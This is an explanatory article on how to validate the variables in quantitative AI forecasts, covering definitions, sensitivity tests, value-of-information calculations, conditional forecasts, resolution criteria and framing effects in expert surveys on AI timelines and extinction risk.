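# Validating the variables in quantitative AI forecasts: definitions, documented assumptions and sensitivity tests

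## What a quantitative AI forecast is made of and what can be validated

A quantitative forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) gives a number or range of numbers for something that has not happened yet, such as the year in which AI systems will be able to do most paid work or the chance of a serious accident before 2035. Forecasters calculate it from other numbers, such as a growth rate, a test result or an expert's probability, using a rule for combining them. Governments, companies and research funders use such forecasts to decide how soon to act and how much to spend. Validating the variables means checking whether each of these numbers has a clear meaning and enough evidence behind it for the decision at hand.

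Researchers have forecast AI progress for about as long as the field has existed, but Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) judged in *Forecasting AI Progress* that most earlier attempts had not worked well. They named one exception. In the 1995 edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that this forecast succeeded because chess has a widely accepted rating, while most of the failed forecasts concerned "machine intelligence" in general, for which nobody had a measure.

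### Four common kinds of forecast

In an expert survey, the organisers ask many researchers for a date or a probability and report a typical answer, usually the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the answer had been 2060.

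To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a curve to several years of measurements and extends it, as Russell and Norvig did. Much recent work extrapolates the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability.

Other forecasters simulate AI research and compute, the processing power used to train an AI system, with equations that project spending, chips and better algorithms into the future. Sarma and colleagues describe two influential examples. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model compares the compute that developers will be able to afford with estimates of what the human brain uses, and gave a median date of around 2050 for human-level AI. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of the research and so speed up the development of better ones.

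Forecasters multiply step probabilities mostly when they estimate risk. They break an event into steps that must all happen, give each a probability, and multiply. Three steps at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.2. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. If a forecaster uses the overall probability of the final step instead, the product will be wrong, and usually too low if the same circumstances favour every step.

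Forecasts often mix these methods. Davidson's simulation needs a value for how far AI can replace human researchers, and where data are lacking, the modeller has to ask experts or guess. The experts Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted leaned towards statistical methods but thought human judgement could usefully supplement them.

### A forecast small enough to check by hand

Trend extrapolation fits on one line. Suppose that the time horizon of the best AI systems doubles every D months. If it stands at H0 hours today, then t months from now it will stand at H0 × 2^(t/D) hours. Setting that equal to a target H* and solving for t gives:

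months to target = D × log2(H*/H0)

The base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings between the present horizon and the target. If the present horizon is 10 hours, the target is 160 hours (a working month) and the doubling time is 5 months, the horizon has to double 4 times, to 20, 40, 80 and then 160 hours, which takes 20 months. These three starting numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of what AI systems can do.

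| Symbol | Meaning | Base case | Part of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | present time horizon | 10 hours | empirical input |
| D | doubling time | 5 months | empirical input |
| H* | target time horizon | 160 hours | definition of the outcome |
| t | months to target | 20 months | outcome |

"Base case" is the modeller's term for the values that a calculation starts from, before anyone varies them.

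### Outcome, inputs, choices, values and structure

The terms for the parts of a forecast come from public policy analysis. Morgan and Henrion (1990), in *Analytica*, a chapter of their textbook *Uncertainty*, use the example of a plant that emits a toxic chemical. How far to cut the emissions is a decision variable, which the decision makers can affect directly. Chance variables are uncertain and outside their direct control, so the analyst describes them with probability distributions. Deterministic variables are calculated from other variables. The objective is the quantity that the decision makers want to maximize or minimize, here the cost of the controls minus the benefit of the lives saved. Calculating it requires a figure for how much money the decision makers think is worth spending to prevent one death.

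The form of a model can be uncertain as well as its quantities. In the chapter *The Nature and Sources of Uncertainty*, Morgan and Henrion (1990) distinguish uncertainty about the slope of a linear relationship between dose and harm from uncertainty about whether the relationship is linear. People may also be unsure of their own preferences.

These distinctions divide an AI forecast into five parts. Suppose that a public agency wants trained inspectors at work by the time AI systems reach the 160-hour target. The outcome is the number of months until then. The empirical inputs are H0 and D, which have true values that someone could in principle find out. The choice variable is the month in which the agency starts hiring. The formula leaves it out, which is a limitation because the agency can calculate a date but can't compare hiring plans. The value judgement is how much worse it is to have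 no inspectors in time than to pay inspectors who have nothing to inspect. The model structure is the assumption that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace.

The target H* is a definition, although it goes into the formula like the inputs. Somebody chose 160 hours to define "AI that can do a month's work", so no measurement could show that value to be wrong. Anyone who prefers a different value is asking about a different outcome.

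Which objections make sense depends on the part of the forecast. Data can show that D is wrong, but the hiring date is a choice with no true value, so an analyst can only try several dates and compare the results. The forecaster can state value judgements openly and let readers substitute their own. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision makers who accept the same forecast may still reach different conclusions, for example because a government official and a venture capitalist weigh security risks and the benefits of innovation differently. Arguing about the doubling time would not settle that disagreement.

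Uncertainty about a formula's structure is harder to handle than uncertainty about an input. Morgan (2006), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, considers structural uncertainty often as important as input uncertainty, or more so. For example, if each doubling came faster than the one before, no single value of D would make the formula right. Morgan and Hadi Dowlatabadi handled structural uncertainty in the climate model ICAM by building in alternative versions of the uncertain relationships, which the user selects with switches.

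Switches between versions of a model help only if one of the versions is roughly right. *Decision-making under model misspecification*, a 2026 paper with an application to climate policy, distinguishes uncertainty within one model, uncertainty across several candidate models, and uncertainty about whether any of the candidates is adequate. In the small forecast, the first kind is not knowing which month the horizon will reach 160 hours, even with the growth process fully known. The second is not knowing whether growth is steady or accelerating. The third arises because success on month-long tasks may not follow any smooth curve through the results on shorter ones, in which case both candidates fail.

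### Two senses of "decision variable"

Modellers use "decision variable" in two senses. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) uses the narrow one, in which a decision variable is a number whose value one can control and every other input is data. The decision nodes in Morgan and Henrion's diagrams are decision variables in this sense.

Whether a quantity counts as a decision variable in this sense depends on who is doing the analysis and what period it covers. In the *Primer*'s example, a factory's capacity is data for next month's production plan but a decision variable for a plan that runs over years. In *Political Decision Making in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a risk-management study of Germany, the government chooses when to impose restrictions, so it can treat the timing as known and try to improve on it, while a company preparing for the same crisis must treat it as uncertain. Similarly,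 an AI developer sets its own spending on compute, while an outside agency has to estimate it.

From here on, "decision variable" has the wide sense of any input or outcome of a forecast whose value could change somebody's decision, and "choice variable" means a quantity that a decision maker sets. The doubling time D is a decision variable for the agency because a longer doubling time might lead it to hire later, even though nobody at the agency can alter D. The wide sense is the useful one for validation. The narrow sense would leave little to validate, because decision makers cannot gather evidence on the true value of their own choices.

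### What "validate" can mean

When people say they have validated a forecast, they may mean they checked that each variable has a definition, that evidence supports its value, that the conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the assumptions, or that events matched the forecast. Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the others.

A variable has to be defined before its value can be checked. Morgan explains the clairvoyant test, which a variable passes if someone who could see the future could give its value without asking what the question meant. "The retail price of gasoline in 2008" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know the place, time of year and octane. "The present time horizon is 10 hours" also fails until the forecaster specifies the tasks, the probability of success and whose working time the hours refer to.

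After defining D, a forecaster still has to justify setting it to 5. Sarma and colleagues cite measurements in which the time horizon at a 50 percent success rate doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025, with signs of a faster recent pace. The forecaster should be able to show which measurements, over which period, support 5 rather than 7. Choosing the period requires a judgement about whether the recent pace will last.

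The forecaster can then change the inputs to see the effect on the result. With D = 7, for example, the target is 28 months away instead of 20. Such tests also show which inputs most need better evidence, and these may not be the ones people expect. Morgan and his colleagues asked nine atmospheric scientists how sulphur pollution behaves in the air and seven health experts how much damage it does (only five of the seven could give probabilities). The atmospheric questions had been widely discussed, but when the team ran the estimates through a model of a coal-fired plant in Pittsburgh, uncertainty about the health damage far outweighed uncertainty about the atmosphere in the estimate of deaths. More research on the atmosphere would therefore have done little to narrow the estimate.

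The small forecast can't be fully compared with events for 20 months, but it can be partly checked sooner, since it implies a horizon of 20 hours after 5 months and 40 hours after 10. These early checks are useful even to a forecaster who could wait, because a forecast can be right about the final date and still have wrong inputs. Suppose the present horizon is really 5 hours and the doubling time is really 4 months. The target is then 5 doublings away, which again takes 20 months, so the forecast would get the date right even though both of its empirical inputs were wrong. A check after 5 months would expose the error, because the horizon would be about 12 hours instead of 20.

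All of this assumes that the computer's calculations match the written description of the model. Simulation specialists call checking this verification, and use validation for checking whether the model fits the world. For example, a spreadsheet that uses the natural logarithm instead of the logarithm to base 2 returns 13.9 months for the base case. Anyone with a calculator and the published formula can find that mistake without knowing anything about AI. Code can also correctly implement a growth pattern that does not exist.

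Such slips are easier to make in larger models. Morgan and Henrion describe how analysts commonly build the model in one program, document it in another and prepare the summary for decision makers in a third, often with different people doing each job at different times. Each revision can then make the three inconsistent. Their remedy is software that keeps each variable's formula, description and source together.

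They also warn that testing policy models against the world is often impractical because the necessary experiments would be unethical or impossible. In their view, this makes the remaining methods, which are documentation, uncertainty analysis, peer review and open debate, even more important.

### The missing checks on AI forecasts

AI forecasters have known about the difficulty for some time. For their 2020 research agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions in rounds and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds. They invited 32 people, of whom 15 took part and 12 completed the final ratings. This small panel ranked how to validate forecasts that events have only partly settled among the highest of its topics.

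In the RAND review, published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, have no track record to check because AGI has not been achieved. Most older predictions were informal and had vague targets. The review cites Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analyzed 95 predictions about AI timelines and could not distinguish expert predictions from non-expert ones, or from ones that had already failed. Forecasters do build track records on short-term questions, such as whether a system will reach a given score by a given year, but Sarma and colleagues caution that skill on these may not carry over to longer-term, vaguer questions about AGI.

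Replication could catch mistakes in forecasts that events cannot yet test, but the review found little of that either. Single teams or individuals typically build the influential models. Independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions, and neither Cotra's model nor Davidson's has gone through that process. Critics have written careful responses to the Biological Anchors report, but a critic can dispute an assumption without running the model, so coding errors could go unnoticed. The reviewers contrast this with weather forecasting, where competing research groups and national agencies have refined their models over decades. The lack of replication matters more because, according to the review, modest changes in the estimates of biological efficiency can move the dates from Biological Anchors by decades.

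The review needs some care as evidence because language models drafted most of its text, which the four researchers then checked and revised, and because the researchers state that it is not a systematic review of the literature. Its finding that replication is scarce therefore rests on their knowledge of the field, not on a count of attempts. The finding is still a reasonable starting point, since a systematic replication of a prominent model would be hard to overlook.

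Sarma and colleagues propose several remedies: independent replication, competing models with different structures, dedicated teams that look for the conditions under which a forecast breaks down, and a shared record of assumptions. The record would list the leading models' parameter choices side by side, so that researchers could see which differences in assumptions lead to different predictions and run their own sensitivity tests. Cotra's model depends on willingness to spend, compute requirements and algorithmic progress. Davidson's has parameters for falling hardware costs, gains in training efficiency and the rate at which AI can substitute for human researchers. Algorithmic progress and training efficiency overlap, so the record could list their values together if somebody first checked that both modellers meant the same quantity. The substitution rate would have an entry for Davidson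 but perhaps none for Cotra, because of a difference in model structure that adjusting the shared parameters would not remove.

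## Choosing variables that bear on a decision

A large forecasting model has more variables than anyone can check thoroughly, so it makes sense to choose which ones to check by starting from the decision the forecast will inform. Ezra Karger, who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, argued for this at a conference panel in June 2026. He said that researchers often begin with the academic literature and should instead begin with the questions policymakers care about (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

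### Working backwards from the options

The method is to list the options, ask which facts would make one option better than another, and keep those facts. Consider the agency that wants trained inspectors at work by the time AI systems reach the 160-hour target. Suppose it can start hiring today or wait six months, and recruiting and training take 12 months. If it waits, the inspectors start work 18 months from now. In the base case the systems reach the target after 20 months, so the agency can wait. It can also wait if the doubling time is 7 months, because the systems then reach the target after 28 months. If the doubling time is 4 months, they reach it after 16 months, and the agency has to start hiring today. Its choice changes at a doubling time of 4.5 months, the break-even value.

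Research that distinguishes a doubling time of 5 months from one of 4 could therefore change what the agency does, but distinguishing 5 from 7 would not, even though that difference moves the forecast by eight months. The time needed to recruit and train inspectors also matters, although it is not in the forecasting formula. If it were 15 months, waiting would leave the agency a month late in the base case. The agency may also find that it has forecast the wrong outcome, because inspectors might have little to do until companies use the systems, which can happen well after a laboratory first builds one.

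Some decisions hardly depend on the forecast date. Sarma and colleagues recommend that investment in innovation continue whatever planners believe about timelines, and that workforce policy respond to effects seen in the labour market. An official who follows that advice would watch job losses more closely than the time horizon. Sarma and colleagues also want planners to agree on observable events that would trigger a review of their assumptions, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own.

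### What an answer is worth

Working backwards from a decision identifies the relevant questions but doesn't rank them by importance. To rank them, analysts calculate each question's value of information, which is how much better they expect the decision to turn out if somebody answers that question before the decision is made.

Suppose an agency would spend $20 million to prepare for an AI milestone and would lose $100 million if the milestone arrived while it was unprepared. If the chance of arrival within two years is 0.3, not preparing has an expected cost of 0.3 × $100 million = $30 million. This is more than the $20 million cost of preparing, so the agency should prepare.

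Now suppose that the agency can first run a trial of current AI systems on long tasks. With probability 0.4 the systems pass, and the chance of arrival rises to 0.6. Otherwise they fail, and it drops to 0.1. (These figures have to average out to the original 0.3, and they do: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3.) After a pass the agency prepares, at a cost of 20. After a failure it does not, because the expected cost of being unprepared is now only 0.1 × 100 = 10. Its expected cost before it knows the result is

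0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14

The trial lowers the expected cost from 20 to 14, so it is worth 6, and the agency should run it if it costs less. No study of this question could be worth more than 14, because even with a perfect forecast the agency would still pay 20 in the 30 percent of cases where the milestone arrives.

By comparison, a poll of researchers might move the chance of arrival to either 0.25 or 0.35. The expected cost of not preparing would then be 25 or 35, and preparing costs only 20. The poll is worth nothing to the agency, because it would prepare whatever the result. The poll could be useful to an agency for which preparing cost 32, because that agency would start out preferring not to prepare and a result of 0.35 would change its decision.

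The calculation assumes that the answer comes early enough to act on and that preparing later costs no more than preparing now. If the trial took 18 months, it would lose much of its value.

### Getting the questions from experts

The probabilities for the trial and the poll were given, but in practice somebody has to think of the indicators and estimate the probabilities. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of getting both from experts. They studied the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting.

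Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would shift it substantially and had at least a 10 percent chance of happening, usually at three successive dates. For each event, the interviewee estimated the probability of extinction if that event happened. The events form a conditional tree, a diagram in which each link shows how much one event raises or lowers the chance of the next.

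The interviewers left the exact wording until after the hour-long interviews. A question-writing team that included them then turned suggestions such as "major progress in interpretability" (research into how AI systems work internally) into questions that someone could later settle without arguing about what counts as major. The team adjusted thresholds so that neither answer was close to certain, since a question with a foregone answer provides no information. The final set had 75 questions.

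Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the extinction risk below 1 percent, then spent about a minute judging each question. The researchers narrowed the list to about a dozen questions and asked the superforecasters to spend around 20 minutes on each. They also gave smaller random sets of questions to 11 experts who were more worried about the risk.

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how far its answer would move a person's probability of extinction, weighted by how likely that person thought each answer was. They reported the score as a percentage of the maximum, where 100 percent means the answer removes all uncertainty about extinction. Among the superforecasters, the top question, at 6.3 percent, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. The second, at 3.6 percent, was whether AI systems would lock many people in some country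 out of things like their assets, voting or the internet by 2030. The best popular question from two public forecasting platforms scored 0.3 percent. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the ones from interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The gap was similar for later dates but not statistically significant.

The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because users of forecasting platforms choose questions for interest rather than relevance to extinction. The sample was also small and unusual. The researchers found their experts through recommendations, and 13 of the 21 put the risk above 10 percent. The worried people were experts and the sceptical ones were superforecasters, so nobody can separate the effect of expertise from that of prior opinion. A single enthusiast could raise a question's average, and every question had at least one respondent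 who learned little or nothing from it. The quick filter also worked poorly. It eliminated a question that ranked first after the researchers restored it for a supplementary survey, and a question picked at random from the bottom half received the experts' second-highest score. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which warning signs matter, though it is better evidence that an hour's interview can produce questions worth asking.

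This score also differs from the worth of the trial and the poll, because McCaslin and colleagues measured changes in belief without considering a decision. A similar calculation based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, gives the trial about 24 percent of the maximum and the poll about 1 percent, even though the poll was worth nothing to the agency. A question that scores zero on belief cannot help any decision that depends on the outcome, so the score is a good way to discard questions. Choosing among the rest also requires considering the options and their costs.

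### Setting choices to stated values

Some of the variables that affect an AI forecast are choices that one party makes, such as a government's limits on chip exports or a laboratory's pause in training. An outsider can reasonably put a probability on the pause, but that probability is useless to the laboratory in its own planning. Suppose the agency in the example gave itself a 50 percent chance of preparing. Its expected cost would be 25, the average of 20 and 30. Neither plan costs 25, and the average omits the difference of 10 between the plans, which should determine the agency's choice. The probability would also be circular, because whether the agency prepares should depend on the forecast.

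The party in control should instead make a conditional forecast, one that assumes a stated event or choice, for each option it is considering. Sarma and colleagues think decision makers have underused forecasts partly because so few are conditional. They point out that an official who knows an event has a 20 percent chance still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

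The Forecasting Research Institute and its coauthors used conditional questions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in May 2026. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or in AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average.

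Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050 without any assumption about AI, and again under three scenarios for what AI systems could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can complete roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can complete almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no human freelancer can outperform it, and autonomous AI researchers do years of work in months or less. Each scenario also covers creative work, everyday assistance and robots. A capability counts only if the system is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than a professional's pay for the same time. The scenarios don't specify how widely AI is adopted.

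The economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Their median forecasts were:

| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment rate, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Workers' share of output, 2030 | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 54.3% |
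| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |

Readers can apply their own view of AI progress to the conditional figures. Weighting the three growth rates by the economists' probabilities gives about 2.5 percent, which matches the forecast they made without assuming a scenario. A reader who gives the rapid scenario a 50 percent chance, the moderate one 30 and the slow one 20 would get about 2.8 percent. This method is approximate, because medians do not strictly average this way. A very different opinion about AI progress therefore changes the growth forecast by only about a third of a percentage point.

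The researchers reached a similar conclusion when they broke down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 16.1 percent of the variation, and disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for 0.3 percent. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. For someone whose decision depends on growth, evidence about how fast businesses adopt AI looks more useful than a better estimate of the doubling time.

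That inference depends on everyone having understood the scenarios in the same way. If two people accept "rapid" but imagine quite different machines, part of their apparent disagreement about economics is about AI. The researchers acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because the written explanations showed broadly similar readings. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* raises a related objection to another of the institute's surveys, which also uses slow, moderate and rapid scenarios but gives respondents no other option. Somebody who expects less than the slow scenario has to choose it anyway, so its 38.6 percent is not the probability that AI will do everything the scenario describes.

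*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also conditions on three scenarios, but calculates their consequences with a model in which AI automates a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. The surveyed economists disagreed about how capability translates into growth, and readers can inspect that step in the model's equations.

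No single respondent controls the pace of AI progress, but a government does control its policies. The 2026 survey therefore also described six policies in detail and asked for growth and labour force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) if the United States enacted exactly one of them by the end of 2026, or none. It asked separately how likely each policy was. These are the economists' median answers for four of the six, with effects in percentage points for 2030:

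| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on participation | Chance of enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | +0.1 | +0.5 | 10% |
| Federal crash programme for AI | +0.3 | 0 | 15% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 | −2.0 | 0.4% |
| Guaranteed federal job | 0 | +1.0 | 0.8% |

A company planning its hiring needs the last column, while Congress needs to compare the effects instead. The effects alone do not settle the choice, since only 13.7 percent of the economists supported the job guarantee, although they expected it to raise participation more than any other policy. The effects are also rough judgements from a small group. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and kept 121, and they suspect that the historical charts on the survey screen may have pulled forecasts towards past values.

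### Forecasts that change what they predict

People's reactions to a forecast can make it come true or prevent it from doing so. Sarma and colleagues call this problem reflexivity and list it among the limitations of current methods. For example, a prediction that powerful AI is close may attract investment that brings it closer, and a warning of an accident may lead to precautions that prevent it and make the warning look mistaken.

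Sometimes no single published number can be right. Suppose that an accident has a 30 percent chance if a government takes no precautions and a 5 percent chance if it does, and that the government acts whenever the published risk is 20 percent or more. Publishing any number from 20 percent up then lowers the risk to 5 percent, while publishing a lower number leaves it at 30 percent. A pair of conditional forecasts, 30 percent without precautions and 5 percent with them, is correct whatever the government does.

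A conditional forecast can still be invalidated by reactions that its conditions don't cover. Publishing two forecasts, one assuming the government takes precautions and one assuming it doesn't, might also lead a competitor to speed up its work, which neither forecast takes into account. Only one of the two can later be compared with events, because the government will either have taken the precautions or not.

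A conditional probability can also mislead people about the effect of an action. Suppose 20 of 100 laboratories see warning signs in their systems. Over the following year, the chance of an accident is 20 percent at a laboratory with warning signs and 2 percent at one without, and pausing halves either risk. If 15 of the laboratories with warning signs pause, and 5 of those without, the expected number of accidents is 1.55 among the 20 that pause, or about 8 percent, and 2.5 among the 80 that carry on, or about 3 percent. A forecaster who correctly reported both percentages would make pausing look dangerous, because most of the laboratories that pause were already at higher risk.

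The links in a conditional tree have the same weakness when used to choose an action, because McCaslin and colleagues did not require them to be causal. One remedy is to write the reason for the choice into the question, for example by asking about a pause that a regulator imposes on every laboratory regardless of warning signs. Forecasters then have to estimate the pause's effects and can no longer treat it as evidence about a laboratory.

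## Defining the outcome so that it can be settled

People can check whether a forecast came true only if they agree on what would count as the event. Forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, the rules for settling a question later. AI forecasts badly need them because the usual names for the outcome, such as "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", cover very different machines. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who discuss AI timelines are often talking about different milestones. He puts the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research appears in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. A reader who remembers only "nearly 50 percent for 2027" may well apply that number to a different milestone, such as an AI that could do every digital task.

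### Turning a concept into a question

The agency that wants trained inspectors has so far described its outcome as AI systems reaching a 160-hour horizon. To turn this into a question, its analysts first write down the concept behind the number, which is AI that does a month of skilled work without help. This concept is too vague to settle the question, but they will need it later to check whether their criteria still capture what the agency cares about.

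They then decide whether the forecast concerns first existence, deployment or social effect. A laboratory may build a system that can do a month's work long before any company uses one, and companies may use such systems for years before job losses or accidents show up in official statistics. The "Automated Coder" milestone in the AI 2027 timelines model concerns first existence, which is the right outcome for a laboratory deciding when to tighten its security. The inspectors will visit companies, so the agency should forecast deployment.

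Next come criteria that somebody can observe, a source that will report them and a date for settling the question. The agency's version might read:

> Will at least 20 companies have used an AI system during 2028 to complete a project that would take a skilled person 160 hours or more, with no employee correcting the system's work? The agency's statistician will settle the question on 31 March 2029 using the annual business survey. If the survey has not appeared by then, the question is void.

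The analysts can test the wording on borderline cases. For example, a company might split a month-long project into forty pieces, give each piece to the AI separately and have an employee combine the results. An employee might approve a purchase halfway through, or the finished work might be so poor that the company throws it away. The analysts should decide such cases in advance, while nobody has a stake in the answer. They might let employees approve spending but not divide up the work, and count only projects whose results the company used. Borderline cases can also show that the criteria don't match the concept. A month of copying invoices into a spreadsheet might meet the written rules, although it isn't what the agency means by skilled work.

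In the clairvoyant test, analysts imagine putting their question to someone who can see the future, which quickly reveals many of these gaps. If they asked "When will AI be able to do a month's work?", the clairvoyant would need to know what kind of work, how often the system must succeed, how much it may cost and whether a system that its developer keeps secret counts. Research on AI progress can't supply those answers, because they are choices about what the question means.

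A question can pass this test and still be impossible to settle, because the answer may depend on something the clairvoyant knows but the agency's statistician doesn't, such as what a laboratory has built in secret. The question therefore also needs a named source and a rule for what happens if that source disappears.

### Tasks and occupations

The 2047 date that Sarma and colleagues cite comes from a survey whose organisers asked about nearly the same outcome in two ways and got answers 69 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the results for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The organisers received answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year.

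"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" gave two groups of respondents different definitions. For one group of 1,714 people, high-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For another group of 774, an occupation is fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply" than people do, and full automation of labor arrives when this holds for all occupations. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

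| Forecast | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance, 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50 percent in 2047, so that year is not the median researcher's answer. An analyst who combined the same answers differently could get a different year.

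The gap between the columns is odd because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, or be very close to it. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since it exceeded sixty years in all three surveys. It had already appeared in the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which 352 researchers on average gave full automation a 50 percent chance within 122 years.

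Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what caused the gap. If the two definitions refer to the same event, they consider the gap a framing effect, meaning that the way of asking changed the answer. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about occupations that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates.

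In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two more possibilities. People may picture physical work when they think of an occupation but not when they think of a task, or they may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. The survey provides weak evidence against the physical explanation. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), but those answers were a minority.

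Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of expert surveys on AI, attributes the gap to essentially just changing the word "tasks" to "occupations". That is too strong, because the questions also differ in other ways. An experiment that changed only that word would show how much of the gap it causes. Until someone runs one, a careful report would give both dates with the wording of their questions, and would not present either as what researchers think about "human-level AI".

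Even a clairvoyant could not always settle a forecast under either definition, because both depend on what laboratories could do. For the narrower tasks in the survey, such as folding laundry, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", should it choose to. A clairvoyant could see what laboratories did, but not what one would have achieved in a year of work it never began. The wording lets researchers answer about technology, which they know, without having to predict business decisions, which they may not. But it makes the answers hard to score, because a demonstration would show that a task is feasible, while the lack of one would leave the question open.

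The abbreviation HLMI is also ambiguous. Grace and colleagues use it for high-level machine intelligence. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang et al., 2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses it for human-level machine intelligence. This is reached when machines collectively perform more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019, regardless of cost. Machines that beat the typical worker at 95 percent of such tasks, at ten times the price, would meet Zhang's definition but fail Grace's on both coverage and cost. The Zhang survey text also contains the older "every task" wording, so readers have to check which definition each number in the paper refers to.

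The 2023 dates are probably outdated as predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months and found that AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters but still expected slower progress than occurred. The comparison between the two wordings does not depend on whether either date is right.

### The format of the answer

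Grace and colleagues also asked for forecasts in two ways. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach each one. The other half were given fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the chance that the milestone would arrive within each. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50 percent point was 17 years away when probabilities were fixed and 34 years away when periods were fixed. The published date of 2047 lies between the two because the researchers weighted both formats equally, not knowing which was more accurate. They had also found earlier dates with fixed probabilities in 2016 and 2022.

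In a third approach, they asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years implied by the 2047 date and far from the 93 years for full automation. However, this estimate concerns single areas of AI and ignores any acceleration.

The largest effect of this kind appeared in work on human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The institute also asked 912 college graduates for the chance that humanity dies out by 2100. Their median answer was 5 percent, compared with 1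 percent for the superforecasters and 6 percent for the experts.

The researchers then asked the same sample again in a different format. They listed ten events with known odds, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and asked people to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than in the first format. For extinction caused by AI, the median dropped from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

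The new format changed both the unit and the list of examples, so nobody can tell how much each affected the answers. People who answer in percent may rarely consider anything below 1, and people who have just read about lightning may feel that extinction is similarly rare. Either way, the public's 5 percent is nearly useless as an estimate of the risk, though it may still be useful for comparing groups that answered in the same format.

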